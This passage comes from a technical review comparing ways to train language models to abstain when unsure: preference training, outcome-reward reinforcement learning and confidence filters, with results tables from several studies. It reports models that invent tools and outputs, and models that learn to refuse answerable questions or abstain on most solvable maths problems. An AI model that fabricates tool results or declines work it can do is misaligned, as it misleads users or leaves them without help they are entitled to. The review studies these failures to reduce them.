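Neither pair compares a correct answer with an abstention, although this looks like a way to make the model answer when it is fairly sure. If the model can't tell its right answer from its wrong one, it learns nothing from the first pair, and the second still trains it to abstain, only less strongly when its confidence is high. Any training to answer rather than abstain has to come from the known questions.

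Wang and colleagues, unlike Song, Hu and colleagues, also trained on questions that the picture couldn't answer. They made some by pairing questions with the wrong pictures, had GPT-4o write others, and gave them all a confidence of zero. "Unknown" therefore covers both facts the model lacks and facts the picture doesn't show.

We can calculate risk from the reported accuracy and abstention rates. The table shows the 7B model's results on two tests outside its training data: A-OKVQA, which asks about everyday scenes, and MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images.

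| Test and method | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, untrained | 78.6% | 21.4% | 100% | 21.4% |
| A-OKVQA, supervised on abstention data | 55.5% | 8.3% | 63.8% | 13.0% |
| A-OKVQA, confidence-aware DPO | 72.2% | 10.1% | 82.4% | 12.3% |
| MMMU, untrained | 34.7% | 65.3% | 100% | 65.3% |
| MMMU, supervised on abstention data | 15.2% | 15.1% | 30.3% | 49.8% |
| MMMU, confidence-aware DPO | 19.7% | 23.7% | 43.3% | 54.6% |

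On A-OKVQA, confidence-aware DPO answered far more questions than supervised tuning did, at slightly lower risk, so it was better at choosing which ones to answer. On MMMU it also answered more questions, but more than half of its answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues score a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, so the DPO model scored below zero on MMMU, worse than a model that never answers.

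It is less certain how much the weighting itself contributed. Compared with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, the weighting raised the average score on outside tests from 26.1 to 31.7 for the 7B model, but only from 31.2 to 32.5 for the 13B model.

### When the needed tool is missing

For tools, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, used DPO to repair a model that reinforcement learning had made worse at abstaining. The model, ReCall-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to reason and then call tools. Its reward depended only on whether it completed the task. The DPO pairs cover two situations:

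- If the needed tool is missing, an honest statement that the model can't make the call beats an invented tool and its invented output.
- If the tool is available, a correct call beats a needless refusal.

Yin and colleagues tested the model on 296 tools, with two requests for each. In the first test, the user asked for a tool by name but the model had no tools. In the second, the model had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They measured task success separately, on held-out problems from SynTool, the synthetic dataset they had used for the reinforcement learning. In these problems, the model had the tools it needed.

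| Model | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B, told not to use unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO reduced hallucination by 34 points in the first test and 29 in the second, far more than an instruction did. The task reward fell by about a quarter. The DPO model still hallucinated more often than Qwen had before reinforcement learning, although it was better at the tasks.

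As a crude comparison, a developer could send a random 48% of requests to the original Qwen and the rest to ReCall-7B. The average task reward would be the same 0.34, and the hallucination rates would be about 64% and 78%. DPO's hallucination rates were 7 or 8 points lower than that mixture's, so the model learned something from the pairs about when to abstain, but much of the change was a return toward its earlier behaviour.

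Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but their experiment shows a drop in utility for one model and one DPO run. They acknowledge that they tried no mitigation other than prompting and DPO. They also don't separate the reward lost to needless refusals from the reward lost to badly made tool calls, and these two problems would need different fixes.

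#### A case with almost no loss

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) reports a better result with similar pairs. For each request, a language model wrote four responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and a statement that the model can't answer. Every request needed a tool, so the direct answer was always made up. Each pair favored the suitable response over one of the other three. Ross and colleagues trained two models with reward-aware preference optimization, a method related to DPO.

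This training reduced the share of questions without tools on which their 8-billion-parameter model preferred a tool call from 19% to 1.2%. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use, the model's accuracy at making correct calls went from 62.2% to 62.5%, and its accuracy at making no call when the tools were irrelevant rose from 36.3% to 78.1%. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at making correct calls fell from 57.9% to 54.0%. Adding the same kind of data to supervised tuning lowered this accuracy more in both models, by 6.2 and 4.7 points.

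The small loss may be due to the mix of training pairs. Ross and colleagues included extra requests for which a tool call was right, and half of their dataset was pairs in which a correct call was preferred to a faulty one, such as one with a missing or wrong argument. Yin and colleagues' pairs teach the model to prefer a correct call to a refusal, but none teach it to prefer a correct call to a faulty one. The starting models also differed, since reinforcement learning had not first given Ross and colleagues' models an overwhelming tendency to call tools. So the loss Yin and colleagues measured isn't inevitable, though nobody has tested Ross and colleagues' method on ReCall-7B.

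### What counts as wrong, and where the labels come from

The four training studies use the same order for different kinds of failure:

| Study | What counts as wrong | Grader | When the model should abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song, Hu and colleagues | An answer that doesn't match the reference in meaning | A language model | It got fewer than 70% of its samples right |
| Wang and colleagues | An answer that doesn't match the reference | String matching, then a language model for answers that fail | It got few samples right, or the picture lacks the answer |
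| Yin and colleagues | Claiming or using a missing tool, or answering without it | DeepSeek-R1, a language model | The needed tool is missing |
| Ross and colleagues | Preferring an unsuitable type of response | A comparison of the probabilities of four supplied responses | The tools provided can't answer the request |

Labels based on a model's ability apply only to that model at one time. If the model learns more facts, the developer has to sample its answers again. Yin and colleagues' labels depend on whether a tool is missing, which is the same for every model, so the labels need no sampling and don't go out of date.

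Labels based on the input can still penalise a correct answer. Yin and colleagues count a direct answer as a hallucination even if it is true, much as some document-based rules reject a correct answer from memory. They limited the problem by removing requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge.

Such labels can also be too easy to guess. He and Chen trained small classifiers to predict whether questions in earlier image benchmarks were answerable. On MM-UPD, a classifier that saw only the text was right 90.2% of the time. In one part of TUBench, the creators made questions unanswerable by blanking out table cells, and a classifier that saw only the image was right more than 99% of the time. A model trained on such questions could learn to abstain when it sees a blank cell, without checking whether the question needs that cell.

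Tool tests can have the same weakness. An empty tool list reveals that the model should abstain, and many of the mismatches between requests and tools in BFCL are obvious. Ross and colleagues therefore wrote requests close to what the available tool does, such as asking for a student's grades when the tool only retrieves student records. To abstain correctly on these requests, the model has to read what the tool can do.

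## Does preference training abstain better than the alternatives?

Most of the comparisons so far set preference training against supervised tuning or against the same model before training. Two other serious options are reinforcement learning that directly rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, and a filter that withholds the model's low-confidence answers. Comparing either with preference training is hard because the resulting systems usually answer different shares of the questions.

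### Comparing models that answer different numbers of questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and a filter sorts the answers by confidence into five groups of 200. From most to least confident, the groups contain 190, 160, 120, 80 and 30 right answers. The table shows the results at three cutoffs. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. The truthful rate here is the share that get either a right answer or an abstention that replaced a wrong one.

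| Answers shown | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Precision | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 200 | 19.0% | 1.0% | 95.0% | 60.0% |
| Top 600 | 47.0% | 13.0% | 78.3% | 76.0% |
| All 1,000 | 58.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |

The first row has the best precision and hallucination rate, the second has the best truthful rate, and the third has the best accuracy. But all three rows use the same model and filter, and differ only in the cutoff.

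Suppose a rival answers 200 questions and gets 184 right. It is worse at choosing what to answer than the first model, which gets 190 right when it also answers only 200. But the rival's 92% precision and 1.6% hallucination rate make it look far better than the middle row.

A filter can answer any share of the questions, depending on its cutoff, while a model trained to abstain normally has one fixed coverage. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the methods' risks at matched coverage, moving the filter's cutoff until the filter answers as many questions as the trained model does.

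Matching is unnecessary when one model gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than another, because that model is better no matter how heavily wrong answers are penalized. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on word problems, the agreement filter gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than their preference-trained model.

In other cases, a bound can show which method is better at the same coverage. Sun and colleagues' token-probability cutoff answered 76.6% of questions and got 37.9% of all questions wrong. To match the 64.0% coverage of Divide-Then-Align, their DPO method, it would have to withhold answers to another 12.6% of questions. Even if all those answers were wrong, it would still get 25.3% of questions wrong, compared with 22.1% for the DPO model. DPO therefore does better at matched coverage, although token probabilities are a weak signal and better filters exist.

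### Outcome rewards against DPO

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning. Its method, also called TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These rewards keep the three-level order of correct, abstain, wrong, but they also set how far apart the levels are. With these values, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

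TruthRL uses GRPO, which scores each response relative to the average of its group. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If correct answers outnumber wrong ones, the abstentions fall below average and become less likely. Whether training encourages the model to abstain on a question therefore depends on its latest samples at each step, whereas in ordinary DPO this is fixed before training starts.

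Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. They also trained it with DPO, with iterative DPO (which rebuilds the pairs from the latest model after each round), with their version of RLKF, and with a binary reward that scores both abstentions and wrong answers as −1. We calculated coverage and risk from the published averages.

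| Method | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.7% | 54.1% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 92.1% | 55.5% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 93.0% | 52.4% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 91.3% | 50.1% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 76.0% | 41.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 83.6% | 51.2% |
| RLKF | 37.0% | 35.4% | 72.4% | 48.9% |
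| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 99.9% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 63.2% | 29.7% |

TruthRL gave more correct answers than DPO and far fewer wrong ones, so it did better, and there is no need to compare them at equal coverage. The third round of iterative DPO, its best, gave almost exactly as many correct answers as TruthRL, but its share of wrong answers was 12.9 percentage points higher. On Wei and colleagues' own score, the share correct minus the share wrong, DPO averaged −10.1, the third round of iterative DPO 12.6, and TruthRL 25.6.

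The DPO baseline had little chance to learn when to abstain, though. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and preferred "I don't know" only if none was correct. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time would count as known 92% of the time. For all other questions, the pairs ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, never above an abstention. This probably explains why DPO left coverage unchanged. Cheng and colleagues' pairs favored abstention on many more questions, and their DPO model abstained on well over a third of TriviaQA. So Wei and colleagues' result shows that online reinforcement learning beats one weak DPO recipe.

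There is some evidence that fresh samples matter in their own right. Iterative DPO improved for three rounds, then got worse in the fourth. When Wei and colleagues added fixed labels to TruthRL's reward, rewarding the model for abstaining on questions it had failed before training, the average score fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying the same while the model changed.

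Xu and colleagues found that their reward model worked better than fixed rewards, but the RLKF row shows the opposite. In Wei and colleagues' tests, TruthRL, which uses fixed rewards, gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than RLKF for both models they trained, with and without retrieval.

#### Fewer errors without better choices

A model can give far fewer wrong answers by abstaining roughly at random. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a correct answer with 2, a refusal with 1 and a wrong answer with −1, which favors answering only when the chance of being right is above 67%. It also rewarded the model for the share of facts in its reasoning that an external knowledge base supports. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, training reduced wrong answers from 234 to 173 for a version of Qwen-7B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

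The model gave five correct answers both before and after training. Random abstention at the same coverage would have kept about four of them, so the test is too small to show that the model was good at choosing when to abstain. About 97% of its remaining answers were wrong. Ren and colleagues' DPO baseline raised the share of wrong answers from 78% to 88%, but its preferred responses came from DeepSeek-R1. The result is therefore weak evidence about training on pairs that rank abstention above a wrong answer.

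### Answering better or withholding better

At a given coverage, a method can lower risk in two ways: by turning wrong answers into right ones, or by withholding more of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by tracking what happens to each answer the model gave before the method was applied. If $N$ is the number of questions, $r_0$ the original share of wrong answers and $c$ the coverage, the risk is

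$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

$$G_{\text{ans}} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}} - N_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{cN}, \qquad G_{\text{dis}} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{abstain}}}{(1-c)N}$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ measures the net gain in correct answers, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer.

In the example above, the filter that shows 600 answers withholds 400, of which 290 were wrong. So $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 72.5%, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is zero and the risk is 21.7%. Suppose a trained model also answers 600 questions. It corrects a net 30 answers, but only 280 of its 400 abstentions replace a wrong answer. Its risk is 18.3%, lower than the filter's even though it abstained less accurately.

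Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in TruthRL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B separately on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, without documents. They then added filters to the original models, matching TruthRL's coverage. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced a wrong answer, compared with 59.5% for a filter based on token probabilities, 74.8% for one that asked the model whether its answer was true, and 84.6% for semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers and measures how much their meanings vary. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better, with a $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5.1 points.

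#### Accuracy training plus a filter

If TruthRL's advantage lies in its answers, a model trained only for accuracy should do as well once it has a good filter. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the same models using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They then fitted a probe to each model and used it to filter the answers.

The table compares preference training with three other ways of training a model to abstain. R-Tuning is supervised, while TruthRL and UCPO use reinforcement learning. UCPO also adjusts the credit for abstaining as training proceeds. Each row gives average risks over the nine combinations of model and question set, at the coverage of the method in the first column.

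| Method, with its abstention reward | Its own risk | Original model + probe | Accuracy-trained model + semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model + probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 25.53% | 22.55% |
| TruthRL, +0.5 | 28.08% | 31.46% | 27.46% | 25.95% |
| TruthRL, 0 | 26.93% | 31.46% | 27.39% | 26.04% |
| TruthRL, −0.5 | 27.33% | 31.18% | 26.97% | 25.88% |

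Accuracy training plus a probe had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.05 points. On the two instruction-tuned models, accuracy training plus a probe did slightly worse than TruthRL, by 0.30 points. The 27 comparisons also overlap heavily, because they compare the same nine accuracy-trained models with three versions of TruthRL. The two approaches seem about equally good on ordinary instruction-tuned models, and accuracy training plus a probe may be better on reasoning models.

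R-Tuning did worse than a probe on a model with no further training. Zhang and colleagues' version trained the model to give the reference answer even to questions it had got wrong, and to add "I am unsure" after those answers. That teaches the model to produce facts it didn't know, so the result is weak evidence against supervised tuning on a model's own correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues did not test DPO, so we can only infer what their results mean for it. The correct answers in Cheng and colleagues' DPO pairs are all ones the model could already produce, and their DPO model probably lost accuracy. If so, its $G_{\text{ans}}$ would be zero or negative, and it could beat a good filter only by choosing better when to abstain. TruthRL, which learns from fresh samples throughout training, did not choose better than semantic entropy. Cheng and colleagues found DPO better than supervised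 tuning on TriviaQA and worse on Natural Questions, but they did not match coverage, so those results don't settle the question either.

### Why the abstention reward is a poor dial

In principle, a developer can control coverage by changing the reward for abstaining. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for abstaining, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above $(1+r)/2$. Raising $r$ from −0.5 to +0.5 should therefore raise this threshold from 25% to 75% and make the model answer far fewer questions.

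In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TruthRL's coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings as the reward for abstaining increased. The exception was Llama on PopQA, where coverage rose from 38% to 46% when it should have fallen. In a test of more closely spaced rewards with Qwen2.5, coverage stayed near 100% at a reward of −1, dropped abruptly at −0.9, and changed little between −0.9 and 0.

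We would expect that pattern if training kept only the order of the rewards. An abstention rewarded at −1 ties with a wrong answer, and one rewarded at −0.9 scores slightly higher. GRPO's rescaling of rewards can have this effect, and He and colleagues blamed it for a similar failure.

#### How a model can stop answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, identify a more serious problem. Write the probability of answering as $\sigma(v)$, let $q$ be the chance that the answer is right, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty for a wrong one. For a single question, training pushes $v$ in proportion to

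$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\big], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)$$

where $v_0$ is the value in the reference model. The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for answering, and the last is the pull of the Kullback–Leibler penalty back toward the reference model. Both are multiplied by $\sigma'(v)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So once the model has nearly stopped answering, the reward and the penalty that should bring it back are both about 250 times weaker.

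This would do no harm if $v$ could change separately for each question, because $v$ would then fall only where answering loses points. But the model uses the same parameters for all questions. If answering every question would lose points on average, the quickest way to improve the score is to answer less often on all of them, including those the model knows.

Che and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B can learn during training to abstain on questions it could answer well. On 500 such questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94 to 97% right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast, then recovered after more than 6,000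 steps.

They built their training mixture to meet the condition for collapse, and made the model choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. Ordinary abstentions aren't decided at a fixed point like this. Zhang and colleagues cite this work to explain TruthRL's narrow range of coverage, but their models kept answering, with coverage ranging from 19% to 92% depending on the questions.

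A second result in Che and colleagues' paper fits better. When the model rarely answers, a GRPO group of $G$ responses contains at most one answer, and the rest are abstentions. After rescaling, that answer scores $\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty for wrong answers. The effective confidence threshold for answering is then 50%, even if the developer chose 90%. TruthRL's standard rewards already imply a 50% threshold, which is one reason Che and colleagues give for its success.

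Wei and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. On CRAG, with retrieved documents, changing the abstention reward from −0.5 to +0.5 lowered coverage from 84.6% to 66.3%. But when they replaced the language model that graded answers with a rule-based check, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A strict check rejects some correct answers, so it could have made answering earn less reward on average than abstaining, and triggered the collapse that Che and colleagues describe.

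DPO should be less prone to this trap. When a pair prefers a correct answer to an abstention, the loss depends on the log odds between them, which change one for one with $v$. The gradient therefore has no factor of $\sigma'(v)$, and its push toward answering grows as the model moves toward abstaining. This follows from the algebra but still needs an experiment. It also requires such pairs in the training data, and Wei and colleagues' DPO baseline had none.

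#### A medical test in which coverage did move

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the same reward on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. It added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option and trained two small models with GRPO.

| Abstention reward | Implied threshold | Granite 2B: correct | Granite 2B: wrong | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen 4B: correct | Qwen 4B: wrong | Qwen 4B: abstained |
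|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Here the reward had a large effect on coverage. One possible reason is that a model choosing among a few lettered options often samples correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for the same question, and when a group contains all three, the size of the rewards still matters after GRPO rescales them.

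The results also fit Che and colleagues' condition for collapse. Before training, and without the extra option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. That is above the first two thresholds and below the last two, and Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% between the second and third. Qwen started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and never collapsed. The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by several points, but Granite's jump is much larger than that.

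The same reward had very different effects elsewhere. Before training, Granite almost never abstained on a set of hard maths problems, so reinforcement learning alone had hardly any abstentions to reward and left the rate at zero. After a supervised warm-up that taught it to abstain on questions it had got wrong, its abstention rate ranged from 5% at a reward of −0.95 to 96% at a reward of 0, where it got only 1.9% of the problems right. With the same kind of warm-up on MedMCQA, the rate stayed between 4% and 8% for every reward from −0.5 to 0.1. To get a particular coverage, a developer would have to find the right reward by trial and error for each model and task.

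### A learned selector, and what happens on new questions

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same question sets, so their results don't show how well a filter works on unfamiliar questions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They trained the model on TriviaQA with four variants of reinforcement learning. Separately, they kept the original model unchanged and trained a selector, a small add-on that estimates whether a proposed answer is correct. They trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's answers and used another 500 questions to convert its scores into probabilities.

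The table averages each method's scores at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement-learning runs had not trained on. At threshold $\tau$, a correct answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$ and an abstention earns zero, so always abstaining would score zero.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: risk | NQ-Open: score | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
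| Original model, threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter on the model's own confidence | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector had higher coverage and lower risk than the confidence filter when the selector's three training runs were combined, and its score was higher in each run. It also beat the best reinforcement-learning variant on all three measures, but it was trained on 2,000 questions, compared with 504 for the reinforcement-learning runs. The differences between the reinforcement-learning variants changed sign from run to run, so the experiment doesn't show which variant is best. It also doesn't show how well a longer reinforcement-learning run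 would do.

On NQ-Open, a question set not used in training, the selector did worse than always saying "I don't know". It still scored a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the model's own confidence. But its probabilities were too high for these harder questions, so only 54% of the answers it released at the 0.65 threshold were right. Recalibrating the selector on some labelled NQ-Open questions might fix this, though Terven and colleagues deliberately left the calibration unchanged.

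Strict grading accounts for some of the shortfall. A human review of 150 responses found 40 that the exact-match rule had wrongly rejected. With those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to distinguish from the score for always abstaining.

Models trained to abstain also have transfer problems, but these vary by method. Wei and colleagues trained Llama models on CRAG and then tested them on GSM8K. TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7% and raised correct ones from 83.0% to 84.6%. R-Tuning made the model abstain on 91.3% of the problems, most of which it could have solved.

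### The case for training the model to abstain

Someone has to build, calibrate and maintain a separate filter. Semantic entropy requires ten more samples for every question. A probe adds almost no computing time, but it needs labelled answers and access to the model's activations, which customers who use a model through a company's servers usually don't have. A model trained to abstain either answers or abstains in a single response, and nobody has to set a threshold when using it.

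A model trained for accuracy is also dangerous to use without its filter. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the binary-reward model answered 99.9% of questions and got nearly half of all questions wrong, while TruthRL got 18.8% wrong. Anyone who gets such a model from its developer and leaves out the filter will have a model that almost always guesses.

A trained model can also give the user a more informative reply than a filter can. A filter has only a score, so it can replace a doubtful answer with "I don't know" but can't explain the doubt. A trained model can explain that it can supply the decade but not the year, or that it lacks a tool it needs. Few of the training methods use this advantage, since many teach a single fixed sentence. A filter that scores a long response as a whole would also have to withhold all of it because of one doubtful claim, whereas a trained model could leave out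 just that claim. The experiments here all use short answers, so they don't test this.

The two approaches can be combined. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to Qwen3-8B after TruthRL training. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination was competitive with accuracy training plus a probe at low coverage, and sometimes better, but it did worse at higher coverage. The probe can make the model abstain more often but not less, because when the model abstains there is no answer for the probe to release.
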